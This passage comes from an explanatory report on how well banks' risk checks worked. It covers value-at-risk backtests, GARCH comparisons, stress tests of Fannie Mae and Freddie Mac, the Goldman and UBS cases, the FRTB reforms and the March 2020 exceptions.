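Bank of America bought the investment bank Merrill Lynch in January 2009, which enlarged its trading business. That may explain part of the increase in VaR, but not why VaR was 2.7 times the actual 1% loss. In *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, a later version of their study, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that US banks' VaRs were again too high after the crisis.

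### What simple GARCH models did better and worse

As in the study of the 1998 crisis, O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' VaRs with simple models that used only each bank's past trading results. They used a GARCH model with normal shocks, refitted daily to the latest two years of results, and historical simulation on the same data.

| Bank | Bank's own VaR | Historical simulation | GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
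| 1 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

During the crisis, GARCH had a lower exception rate than the bank's own model at four of the five banks, and its exceptions clustered significantly at only one. It had also been more accurate before the crisis, with exceptions on 0.7% to 1.1% of days at the four banks with enough data. Its average VaR at those four banks was only about half the bank's own. But during the crisis it still had significantly more exceptions than its confidence level implied at all five banks.

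GARCH's main fault was that it overreacted to large losses. In the earlier example, the GARCH model's VaR is 2.33% on an ordinary day. If the bank then has a loss of 25 standard deviations, which is 25%, the model squares that loss and the next day's VaR jumps to 18.5%. Even if the following days are ordinary, the VaR is still 13.6% a week later. At Banks 2 and 4, which had losses of about this size, the GARCH forecasts were often far too high afterwards.

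The banks' models also used data on current positions, which GARCH lacked. At two of the three banks with the better crisis records, the bank's own VaR correlated more closely with the size of the next day's profit or loss than the GARCH VaR did. A bank's VaR could therefore be too low on average and still better predict which days would be turbulent. At Banks 2 and 4, neither measure had significant predictive power in the crisis.

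O'Brien and Szerszen suggested combining the two kinds of information. A bank could revalue its current positions at past market prices, as in historical simulation, and then fit a GARCH model to the resulting series of hypothetical profits and losses. This method would still not show which positions to cut.

More elaborate models did not reliably do better. In Tran's data, replacing the normal distribution with one that allows more extreme values helped in the crisis, as expected. With two years of data, the GARCH model with a Student's t distribution passed the coverage test in the crisis at five of the seven banks, and the normal version passed at two. Before the crisis, the normal version passed at five banks and the t version, which was usually too cautious, passed at two. An analyst who chose between them using the pre-crisis backtest would have picked the one that did worse in the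 crisis.

But at Banks 2 and 4 in the US data, the t version had more exceptions than the normal one. Its fitting procedure treated the very large losses as rare events in a stable market, so they did not raise the volatility forecast much. The two studies also had opposite results for filtered historical simulation, which rescales past returns to current volatility. It had fewer exceptions than plain historical simulation at all five US banks but more at all seven of Tran's, which suggests that the result depends on details of the banks' data or the researchers' calculations.

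O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a model that explicitly allowed for jumps in profits and losses. It responded slowly and had many large exceptions in the crisis, because estimating how often jumps happen requires a long history.

Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the VaR, was even harder to estimate. The version that O'Brien and Szerszen examined most closely was reasonably accurate before the crisis. During the crisis, its estimates for exception days were 17% to 45% below the average loss on those days. Averaged over all days, however, the estimates were higher than that average loss, because they rose steeply only after a large loss.

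### Were exceptions an early warning?

The Basel Committee designed its count of exceptions to identify weak models, and by that standard the warnings came quickly. UBS's 16 exceptions in one quarter were enough to put it in the red zone by the end of September 2007, almost a year before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. But because an exception is itself a large loss, the count gave no warning before the losses began, and the earlier years without exceptions had shown no sign of trouble.

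The counts may not have shown which banks were in danger. *Risk* reported five banks' counts for the third quarter of 2007 in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. Some of these banks used a 95% VaR, for which a correct model produces about three exceptions a quarter.

| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions | Expected | What happened in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 | Survived with state aid |
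| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 | Survived without state aid |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 | Near collapse and emergency sale in March |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 | Survived with state aid |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 | Bankrupt in September |

Lehman had the best record of the five. Its three exceptions were its first of the year, and a correct model has about a 62% chance of producing at least that many in a quarter. Bear Stearns had too many, but UBS and Credit Suisse had far more relative to the number expected from their models. Five banks are too few to rule out a connection between exceptions and failure. But none of Tran's seven banks collapsed either, even though Deutsche Bank had about six times the expected number of exceptions and Société Générale about seven times. Another *Risk* article, *Exceptions to the rule*, concluded that exceptions could not be used to predict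 which banks would fail or get into difficulty.

One reason is that VaR covers only daily trading losses. Bear Stearns and Lehman collapsed when lenders and clients withdrew their money, a danger that depends on how much a bank has borrowed, for how long, and whether it can sell its assets. Assets that seldom trade may also produce few exceptions, because a bank can be slow to mark them down. Some banks' VaRs had also been more cautious beforehand than others', so the same loss could be an exception at one bank but not at another.

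The exceptions did reflect faulty models. Merrill Lynch acknowledged in 2007 that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said it would revise its models to assume higher correlations between assets. UBS's own inquiry into its subprime losses found its investment bank's dependence on VaR "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. But repairing a model took time, and UBS still had 25 exceptions in a single quarter more than a year after its first 16.

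## Which checks gave warning, 2006 to 2009

The price of protection against losses on subprime mortgages became prohibitive after the second quarter of 2007, according to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). UBS's exceptions began to mount in the third quarter, too late for a bank to hedge cheaply. To be useful, a check had to give warning by about the spring of 2007, and somebody had to act on it.

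The group consisted of seven supervisory agencies from five countries. They sent a questionnaire to 11 of the largest banks and securities firms, met their senior managers in November 2007, and compared the practices of firms that had lost little with those of firms that had lost a lot.

### What the firms that lost less did

Most of the losses came from "super-senior" tranches of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools tranches of existing mortgage securities and divides the pool into new tranches. The super-senior tranche is the last to lose money, and rating agencies gave it their top rating.

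A CDO's super-senior tranche can go from safe to worthless very quickly. Suppose a CDO owns BBB tranches from many mortgage pools. Each BBB tranche starts to lose money when its pool has lost 5%, and is worthless at 7%. The super-senior tranche is safe until the CDO has lost 40% of its assets.

| Loss in every mortgage pool | Loss on the CDO's assets | Loss on the super-senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
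| 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5.8% | 40% | 0% |
| 6.4% | 70% | 50% |
| 7.0% | 100% | 100% |

The example assumes that all the pools do equally badly, which is roughly what happens when house prices fall nationally.

Super-senior tranches were too new to have a long price history, so some firms used the price history of AAA corporate bonds instead. A corporate bond depends mainly on one company's finances, whereas a super-senior tranche loses principal only after losses on the underlying pool pass a threshold. A VaR model could therefore pass a backtest on the bond prices and still be useless for the tranches the bank owned.

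The firms that lost less distrusted the ratings and employed specialists to assess the mortgages behind the securities. A few had their own valuation models for super-senior tranches before the third quarter of 2007, which gave them time to consider selling or hedging. Once there was little trading, some firms made their traders sell part of a position just to find out its price. Firms that lost more kept valuing the tranches at or near face value while the underlying mortgages deteriorated.

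Poor valuations also undermine a VaR backtest. An asset whose recorded price never changes causes no exceptions until the bank corrects the price, and then the whole loss is recorded on a single day. The supervisors traced some of the 2007 exceptions to such sudden revaluations.

The more successful firms also compared several measures of risk. Some looked at the total face value of their positions, a crude measure that doesn't depend on assumptions about hedges or correlations. Several other firms had recorded zero risk whenever they owned both a bond and insurance against its default, because the two prices had moved together in the past. One firm recommended a 95% VaR that responded quickly to volatility, because losses exceed it often enough to make managers ask questions regularly.

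Stress tests helped only if they used information that VaR did not. Several firms that lost money had based their VaR and their simplest stress tests on the same historical data, so the tests "provided no new information". Risk managers at less successful firms also had trouble getting senior managers, who found larger shocks less plausible, to take severe scenarios seriously.

At the better firms, senior managers questioned the models' results and shared information across departments. Some of these firms had identified their main risks by mid-2006, which left them up to a year to act.

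These comparisons are weak evidence about any single practice, because the supervisors knew which firms had lost money and had only 11 to compare. Suppose five of the 11 firms did well, and five used a practice that made no difference. At least four of the five users would be among the successful firms about 7% of the time by chance. If the supervisors examined 20 such practices, each adopted independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one misleading pattern this strong would be 75%.

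The Senior Supervisors Group acknowledged that it reached its findings before the crisis was over. It considered results only up to the end of 2007, and a firm that looked well run then could still fail in 2008. The case for independent valuation is stronger than the pattern across firms alone would suggest, because a firm can hardly sell an overpriced asset in time if it does not know the asset is overpriced.

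### Ten losing days at Goldman Sachs

In December 2006 Goldman Sachs's mortgage business lost money on ten trading days in a row. "It wasn't a lot of money," David Viniar, the chief financial officer, told Nocera for *Risk Mismanagement* (2009). Goldman compared its daily profits and losses with what its risk models implied, and Viniar, who later spoke of 25-standard-deviation moves, called a meeting about the losses. The meeting took place on December 14, according to Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months*.

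About 15 people spent three hours reviewing a report of every position the firm held. They reached no firm conclusion about where the market was heading, but higher volatility and falling prices worried them, according to *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*. The traders felt the market would get worse before it got better. The group decided to get "closer to home", which meant reducing the firm's exposure. The next day the head of the mortgage business, Dan Sparks, told his team to cut its holdings.

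A count of exceptions could easily have missed this signal, because it treats ten small losses as ten good days.

The run of losses was not strong evidence by itself. If a desk is as likely to lose money as to make it on any day, the chance of at least one run of ten losses in a 250-day year is about 11%. A bank with 20 such desks, all independent, would see at least one such run in nine years out of ten. For a desk that makes money on 60% of days, the chance is about 1.5% a year. A check this sensitive produces false alarms, but each one leads only to a meeting. At Goldman, the decision to sell also depended on the review of positions and the traders' judgment.

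The check worked only because Goldman valued almost all its holdings at market prices every day. A bank that kept its mortgage securities at face value would have recorded no losses.

Viniar had an interest in presenting the episode as ordinary prudence, but Senate investigators described it differently. According to their report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the mortgage department still had a net bet of $6 billion on subprime assets in December 2006, but by February 2007 Goldman had a net bet of about $10 billion against mortgage securities. This reversal went well beyond reducing risk. The investigators wrote that the bet against mortgage securities and a later one generated billions of dollars in gross revenue.

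Viniar testified that net revenue from residential mortgage products was under $500 million in 2007, about 1% of Goldman's total, and negative for 2007 and 2008 combined. Both accounts can be right, because gains on the bets offset losses elsewhere. The daily review explains why Goldman started to sell in December 2006, but not why it went on to bet so heavily against the market. The review also didn't protect Goldman from its share-trading losses in August 2007.

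### How $50 billion dropped out of sight at UBS

UBS was adding to its super-senior tranches while Goldman was selling, and held about $50 billion of them by the start of the crisis. UBS wrote down $42.8 billion on mortgage-related and similar securities in 2007 and the first half of 2008, about half of it on these tranches.

UBS explained its losses to shareholders in April 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, Switzerland's bank supervisor, also investigated and confirmed the bank's main conclusions in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). UBS had not understood the size or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

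In large part because the tranches were rated AAA, UBS treated them as adding nothing to VaR, so they did not appear in its key internal risk reports. A limit on the face value of such positions would have been a second safeguard, but most of its business lines had none.

UBS's reports to senior managers showed only net figures and also left out any position that the bank considered fully hedged. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS would have reported no exposure on a $1 billion position with such a hedge, but if the position had fallen by 20%, the bank would have lost $200 million and recovered only $20 million to $40 million.

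UBS's VaR and stress tests relied on five years of data from a period of growth, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. In mid-2007 that data went back only to 2002, so it left out the crises of 1987 and 1998 and the last large regional falls in house prices. With harsher assumptions, the tests might have shown the disruption in advance, but the bank had rejected such assumptions as unrealistic.

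Some people inside UBS raised concerns. Its research analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". Internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could quickly wipe out the tranches that protected a AAA-rated CDO. The committee ordered a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. In May 2007 managers in the business that held the tranches were still planning to expand, which would have required higher VaR limits.

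Listening to the analysts might not have been enough, because they expected the subprime market to deteriorate but did not expect AAA securities to suffer. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission also pointed out that almost all other market participants had made the same mistakes, and that supervisors had missed the danger too. As the bank's supervisor, the commission had a reason to stress how widespread the errors were.

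UBS's VaR, stress tests and risk reports all relied on the same optimistic view of AAA securities, so their agreement meant little. Goldman's daily results came from market prices, so they could contradict its models, and the executive who read them had the authority to call the traders together. Two banks are too few to show that this difference decided the outcome, and both accounts rely heavily on what the banks said about themselves.

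### The official stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. Starting in 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran a stress test every quarter to decide how much capital they needed. In all 24 quarters, both companies held more capital than the test required. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

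To find out what went wrong, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. The test had four main steps:

1. OFHEO fitted a model of default and early repayment to past loans. Its inputs included the age of the loan, the original loan-to-value ratio and the probability that the borrower owed more than the home was worth.
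2. It adjusted the model to reflect the worst regional losses on record, on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984.
3. Every quarter, it applied the model to the companies' current loans and projected defaults over ten years of falling house prices and large changes in interest rates.
4. It calculated the resulting losses, net of income from fees, and the capital needed to survive them.

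OFHEO fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it while the rule was in force. One possible reason is that the law required the agency to publish the whole model, which made changes cumbersome.

Frame and colleagues first tested the model's default predictions separately from the stress scenario, by running it on the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. At the end of 2007 it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but about 2.0% did. In 2008 it still predicted about 0.5%, and 2.5% defaulted. The model had also predicted too few defaults between 2002 and 2006, but the errors were small enough to look harmless.

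Refitting the model every quarter to the latest seven years of data would have cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The effect of the loan-to-value ratio changed the most. In data from before 2000, loans above 90% of the home's value were about four times as likely to default as loans below 60%, but in data from 2001 to 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

Adding more inputs improved the predictions further. Local unemployment and county house prices helped most, while credit scores and documentation made little difference. These mostly safer loans show less sign of the hidden decline in lending standards that may have misled subprime models.

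The house-price scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed a fall of 11% from peak to trough, but prices fell by almost 18%. In the scenario, prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters. That mattered because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

The table shows when each version of the test would have projected losses above the companies' legal minimum capital for guarantees, 0.45% of the loans.

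| Model | With OFHEO's house-price scenario | With the actual fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Around the start of 2007 |
| Refitted, with more inputs | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 |

Correcting either fault alone would have brought the warning forward by about nine months, and correcting both and adding inputs by almost two years. Projected losses depended heavily on the model. Under OFHEO's own scenario, the projected losses for September 2008 were 0.51% of the loans with the original model, 1.7% with the refitted one and 3.7% with the extra inputs.

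The right-hand column relies partly on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues do not think a scenario is flawed just because reality turned out worse. Requiring enough capital to survive any imaginable crash could cost more than it was worth. But they fault OFHEO for assuming that prices would rise before falling.

Even the improved test had a serious weakness, because OFHEO counted only the loans the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. According to the improved test, the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues found implausible. In 2002, Congress's audit office had advised against including future loans because assumptions about them would be speculative.

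With an earlier warning, OFHEO would also have faced difficult choices. The companies would have had to raise a lot of capital quickly, charge higher fees or guarantee fewer mortgages. Any of these could have made mortgages harder to get and deepened the crisis.

### Why other stress tests were mild

Banks' own stress tests were often mild. Haldane (2009), the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, said in the speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* that this was partly because risk managers tended to forget old disasters. Financial crises had come about ten years apart, in 1987, 1998 and 2007. Haldane suggested that managers and their models ignored anything more than ten years old, according to *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games*. The more recent data were unusually favourable.

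Haldane also blamed incentives. Losses of $60 billion and $200 billion would both ruin a bank with $50 billion of capital. If its managers expect the government to rescue it in either case, they gain little by preparing for such losses. He added that banks ran stress tests grudgingly and did not really use them to manage risk.

Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because public authorities' tests of entire banking systems also failed. In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann (2009) write that few if any of those tests found serious weaknesses before the crisis. They also compared simple stress tests with what happened in a large sample of past banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak when a crisis began, the vast majority of scenarios based on historical data were less severe than what followed.

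The models' structure was another problem. In a typical model, a shock first hits the economy and then causes losses at banks, but economic growth around many past crises did not fit this pattern. Alfaro and Drehmann also noted that the models reflect average behaviour, and statistical relationships tend to break down in a crisis. A more severe scenario therefore does not solve the problem if the model converts it into losses using relationships from normal times.

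Bank analysts who described a house-price "meltdown" in 2005 showed that the effects of a severe scenario could be calculated, but they thought a meltdown very unlikely. A stress test should show the effects of a severe scenario however unlikely it seems, but managers still have to decide whether to prepare for it.

Stress tests were more useful once the crisis had begun. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, concluded that tests of whole banking systems were poor at giving early warning but could help authorities manage a crisis. In February 2009 the US government announced a stress test of the 19 largest US banking companies. Many observers credited the test with reducing uncertainty about the banks. The Treasury helped by promising capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money privately.

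### What each check showed, and when

Testing a subprime default model on each new vintage of loans could have given the earliest warning. Rajan and colleagues made this comparison after the crisis. By the end of 2005, a lender running the same test could have seen large errors for loans made in 2003, and a year later it could have seen larger errors for loans made in 2004.

However, the errors might not have alarmed a lender at the time, because rising house prices were keeping losses low. Goldman's signal was much cruder but harder to ignore, because it came with falling prices and immediate losses.

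| Check | What it showed | By what date | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage count | 2 to 16 exceptions at each of the supervisors' surveyed firms in one quarter | End of September 2007 | Many firms planned to revise their VaR models |
| Clustering test | Clustered exceptions at all five US banks in Federal Reserve data | After June 2007, since there were few or no exceptions before | Researchers published the result years later |
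| Out-of-time vintage check | A subprime model missed 42% of defaults on 2003 loans and 56% on 2004 loans | End of 2005 and end of 2006 | Researchers did the check only after the crisis |
| Stress test | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac appeared to have enough capital | No warning until the third quarter of 2008; second half of 2006 with a better model and the actual fall in house prices | The government took over both companies in September 2008 |
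| Daily loss review | Ten losing days in a row in Goldman's mortgage business | December 14, 2006 | Goldman began cutting its exposure the next day |
| Independent valuation | Super-senior tranches could lose value despite their ratings | Before the third quarter of 2007, at a few firms | These firms generally avoided large unexpected write-downs |

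## Rewritten bank risk rules and the crash of March 2020

In 2009, regulators began to rewrite the capital rules for banks' trading. Only some of the new rules were in force in early 2020, when the pandemic reached world markets and US share prices fell by a third in under five weeks.

### Stressed VaR

A capital requirement that depends on recent VaR is lowest after a long calm, when the bank may be about to need the capital most. The Basel Committee responded in July 2009 by adding a second figure, stressed VaR. A bank calculates it for its current positions, using market movements from the one-year period that would have hurt those positions most. Before 2020 that period almost always came from the 2008 crisis, according to *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, a study by Federal Reserve staff (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021).

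Under the US rule, the main part of the requirement became

$$\text{capital} = m \times (\text{VaR} + \text{stressed VaR})$$

where $m$ is the multiplier from the Basel zones, between 3 and 4. Take a bank with a ten-day VaR of $158 million, as in the earlier example, and suppose that its stressed VaR is three times as high.

| Situation | VaR | Stressed VaR | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
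| Calm market | $158 million | $474 million | 3 | $1.90 billion |
| VaR doubles | $316 million | $474 million | 3 | $2.37 billion |
| VaR doubles and the bank has ten exceptions | $316 million | $474 million | 4 | $3.16 billion |

Under the 1996 rule, this bank would have needed $474 million in the calm market and twice as much when its VaR doubled. With stressed VaR, it starts with four times the capital, and the requirement rises by only 25%. But ten exceptions bring the increase to 67%, because they raise the multiplier on both VaR and stressed VaR. Failing the backtest therefore adds more to the requirement than it did under the 1996 rule.

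US regulators also changed the profit or loss that banks compare with VaR. Banks now use the gain or loss they would have made by holding the previous evening's positions unchanged for a day. This hypothetical result excludes trades made during the day, as well as the fees and commissions that had made earlier backtests look better.

### Expected shortfall and a test for each desk

Stressed VaR was a quick repair. The committee published its full replacement, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and revised it in 2019. The trading book is the set of positions a bank holds for trading.

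The FRTB bases capital on expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of results, instead of VaR. This answers Danielsson's objection that VaR does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose a bank's model gives 1,000 equally likely results for the next day, and the bank then sells options that add $10 million to each of the nine worst losses. Its 99% VaR, the tenth-worst loss, does not change, but its expected shortfall, the average of the 25 worst, rises by $3.6 million.

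Using 2.5% keeps the two measures close when extreme losses are rare. For a normal distribution, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. For the Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the figures are 2.91 and 2.62.

Banks calculate expected shortfall only for a stressed period, so a rise in current volatility no longer raises the requirement directly. Under the older rule a crisis could count twice, once in VaR and once in stressed VaR. In simplified notation, the requirement for desks that use their own models is

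$$\max\left(\text{ES}_{t-1} + N_{t-1},\;\; m_c\,\text{ES}_{\text{avg}} + N_{\text{avg}}\right)$$

Here $\text{ES}_{t-1}$ is yesterday's expected shortfall and $\text{ES}_{\text{avg}}$ is its average over the past 60 days. The multiplier $m_c$ rises from 1.5 to 2 as exceptions accumulate. $N$ is a separate charge for market factors with too few real prices to model, a problem already seen with super-senior mortgage tranches.

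The FRTB also requires banks to test each trading desk separately. When a bank tests only its desks combined, a cautious model at one desk can hide a poor one at another. Each desk now has to pass a backtest and a second test that compares the profits its risk model implies with those calculated from the prices the desk uses. A desk that fails either test must use the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators that usually requires more capital.

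The desk backtest is lenient because it allows up to 12 exceptions a year from a 99% VaR. A desk with a true exception rate of 4%, four times the modelled rate, would average ten exceptions a year and fail in only about one year in five.

Regulators still test the models by counting exceptions, a weakness dating from 1996, even though capital now depends on the size of the losses beyond VaR.

### The reform in December 2026

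Banks in the US, the EU and the UK were still calculating their capital under the older rules in early December 2026.

US regulators first proposed their version in July 2023 and published a new proposal in March 2026, according to ISDA, the trade association for derivatives markets. The March proposal would apply the market-risk rules only to banks with at least $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities, up from $1 billion. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected the Fed to finalize the rules that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*. The Fed scheduled its vote for December 10, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

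According to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*, the European Commission postponed the FRTB until January 1, 2027, and in June 2026 issued temporary changes that banks can use for three years from that date. The Commission also planned to start work on permanent changes to keep EU banks on equal terms with US banks, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*. The UK's new rules also take effect on January 1, 2027, except for the part on banks' own models, which starts a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026).

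Among the banks elsewhere that already follow the FRTB, Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standardised approach, as Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. Risk managers expect few desks to use their own models even after regulators soften the rules, according to Wilkes (2026) in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*. If the risk managers are right, the improved backtests will matter less than their designers intended, because desks that use the standardised approach do not have to pass them.

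### Fifty-seven exceptions in one quarter

In March 2020, US banks used stressed VaR and the hypothetical profit measure, but did not use expected shortfall or desk-level tests for capital. The nine systemically important banks that Abboud and colleagues studied had 57 exceptions in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each. Over the quarter's 62 trading days, a correct 99% model should have produced about 0.6 per bank. Six exceptions in a year are enough to put a bank in the yellow zone, and most of these came within a few weeks.

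The number of VaR exceptions that banks publicly disclosed varied widely. Wells Fargo had eight, JP Morgan and Bank of America seven each, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley six each, and Citi and State Street four each, according to Risk.net's *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*. BNY Mellon had none. On some days losses were more than four times VaR.

The exceptions came from losses in several markets. Credit losses contributed to 50 of the 57, interest-rate losses to 32, and losses on shares and on everything else to smaller numbers. Losses across the four categories totaled $6.3 billion on those days, about $110 million per exception. Interest-rate losses came early in the crash and losses on shares came later.

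The table compares the crash's extreme market moves with those of 2007 to 2009 and with the most severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's 2020 stress test, which the Fed had published on February 6. The VIX index measures the volatility that option prices imply for the US share market over the next month.

| Market measure | Worst day, early 2020 | 1% worst day, 2007–2009 | Largest move, first quarter of 2020 | Stress scenario |
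|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −12% | −6% | −34% | −26% |
| VIX | +24.9 points | +7.0 points | +70.6 points | +49.4 points |
| 10-year Treasury yield | −0.21 points | −0.17 points | −1.34 points | −0.60 points |
| Extra yield on top-rated 5-year municipal bonds | +0.52 points | +0.14 points | +2.15 points | +0.28 points |
| Cost of insuring investment-grade corporate bonds | +33% | +10% | +247% | +433% |
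| Commercial mortgage securities | −2.8% | −3.4% | −11.7% | −44% |

Comparing the S&P 500's 12% fall on March 16, 2020, with a 6% fall in 2007 to 2009 exaggerates the difference between the two periods. The 12% fall was the worst of 2020, but about seven days in the earlier period had falls larger than 6%. The worst day of 2008 was a fall of 9%, which is still smaller than 12%.

The stress scenario was far too mild for municipal bonds, where the actual move was more than seven times as large, and much too harsh for corporate credit and commercial mortgages. A bank that used it to check its positions would have focused most on the wrong markets.

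Despite the exceptions, the largest banks made money from trading in March 2020. They lost money on the positions they held each morning, but earned more on new trades during the day because customers traded heavily. In 2008 trading had fallen sharply, and the banks had suffered large trading losses. VaR does not cover income from new trades, so an exception in 2020 was a poor guide to whether a bank was in trouble, though it was still a fair sign that the model had underestimated the risk of the existing positions.

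### What simpler models would have done

Abboud and colleagues tested six standard VaR models on data from the same quarter to find out whether the banks' models were at fault. They applied each model to US shares, Treasury bonds, corporate bonds and an equal mix of the three. Some versions used week-old market data, because banks can take time to load new data, and some kept the GARCH parameters fitted in 2019.

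| Model | Shares | Treasury bonds | Corporate bonds | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, refitted daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, refitted every two weeks | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters from 2019 and week-old data | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, week-old data | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The banks' average of 6.3 exceptions was close to the best result for the mixed portfolio, although their real portfolios were much more complicated. The study attributed the exceptions more to unusual markets than to deficient models.

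The same table also contains evidence against the models. For the mixed portfolio, the worst GARCH version had 11 exceptions. Using current data would have avoided two, and refitting the parameters another three. Slow updating, which a bank can reduce, therefore caused almost half of that version's exceptions.

The mixed portfolio did worse than any of its parts under five of the six models. A likely reason is that Treasury bonds usually gain when shares fall, which makes the mix look safer than its components. On some days in March 2020 investors sold bonds and shares together, and this protection failed. The relation between markets changed, as well as the volatility of each.

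Six exceptions is about ten times the number expected from a 99% VaR, so the banks only did as well as a simple GARCH model that also failed. The banks probably had an advantage over the model, because they tended to set VaR too high in calm periods. The study acknowledges that this may have reduced their exceptions. A GARCH model with the same cushion would presumably have had fewer than six. The banks' VaRs may therefore have started higher than the model's but risen more slowly, leaving a similar number of exceptions.

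### Why even a daily GARCH model fell behind

A GARCH model can react to volatility within a day, but the strength of its reaction depends on coefficients fitted to past data. The reaction coefficient $a_1$ is the weight on yesterday's squared return, $r_{t-1}^2$, and $b_1$ is the weight on yesterday's variance, $h_{t-1}$. Abboud and colleagues fitted the model to the 261 trading days before March 6, 2020, and again to the 261 days before March 28. Their estimate of $a_1$ rose from 0.29 to 0.39.

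Suppose the bank has just lost three standard deviations, so that $r_{t-1}^2$ is nine times $h_{t-1}$. Leaving out the small constant, the next day's variance with the earlier coefficients is

$$0.286 \times 9 + 0.587 = 3.16$$

times the old one, and VaR rises by a factor of $\sqrt{3.16}$, or about 1.8. With the later coefficients the variance is 4.15 times the old one, and VaR doubles. A bank that used the earlier coefficients would have raised its VaR after each shock, but not by enough.

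The persistence of volatility changed even more. The sum $a_1 + b_1$, which is the average share of an increase in variance that remains after one day, rose from 0.873 to 0.996. Half of an increase fades in about five trading days at the lower value and in about eight months at the higher one. The model fitted before the crash was therefore wrong about how long the turmoil would last as well as how violent it would be. The eight-month figure is imprecise, because a small error in a sum so close to 1 changes it a great deal.

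The rise of 0.11 in the reaction coefficient is also uncertain, because the two estimates have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.11. If the samples were independent, a difference of this size could easily be chance. This is only a rough check, because the samples share all but about 15 days. The frozen model's three additional exceptions are consistent with the change in coefficients, but they come from the same few weeks of data.

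Refitting can't fully solve this problem, because the losses that raise the coefficient are the ones the model should have predicted. Berkowitz and O'Brien had seen fitted GARCH parameters jump in the same way when the 1998 crisis entered the data.

### Exceptions that could be predicted

Anderson and Mawhirter (2023), in *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, found a less reassuring result in data that regulators collect from individual trading desks. Two things a bank knew in advance could predict its exceptions, namely the number of exceptions in the past ten business days and the level of the VIX.

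If a 99% VaR is correct every evening, nothing known that evening helps predict an exception the next day. The chance is 1% whether the VIX is at 15 or at 60. Suppose instead that it is 1% when the VIX is low and 5% when it is high. If results are normally distributed, the bank's VaR on high-VIX days is only 1.64 standard deviations instead of the required 2.33. The bank could have used the VIX, which is public, to correct the error by raising VaR by about 40% on those days.

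This test is more demanding than counting exceptions. The ten-day count would also catch exceptions that fall every second day, which Christoffersen's test misses.

Past exceptions predicted new ones better during the pandemic crisis than in 2019, which is consistent with models that were adequate in a calm market but too slow in a turbulent one. An earlier version of Anderson and Mawhirter's study had found that the desks' VaRs adjusted slowly to new information. Anderson and Mawhirter found no single market factor that was related to exceptions on the day they happened, so the banks do not seem to have left out one particular risk, such as the oil price. Their results held across asset classes as well as in total.

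The two studies, both of which Chris Anderson worked on, differ more in how they explain the exceptions than in the facts they report. The comparison with GARCH shows that switching to that well-known model would not have prevented most of the exceptions. The desk data show that the banks' VaRs left out information available at the time. Both findings can be true, and the GARCH model's exceptions might also have been predictable.

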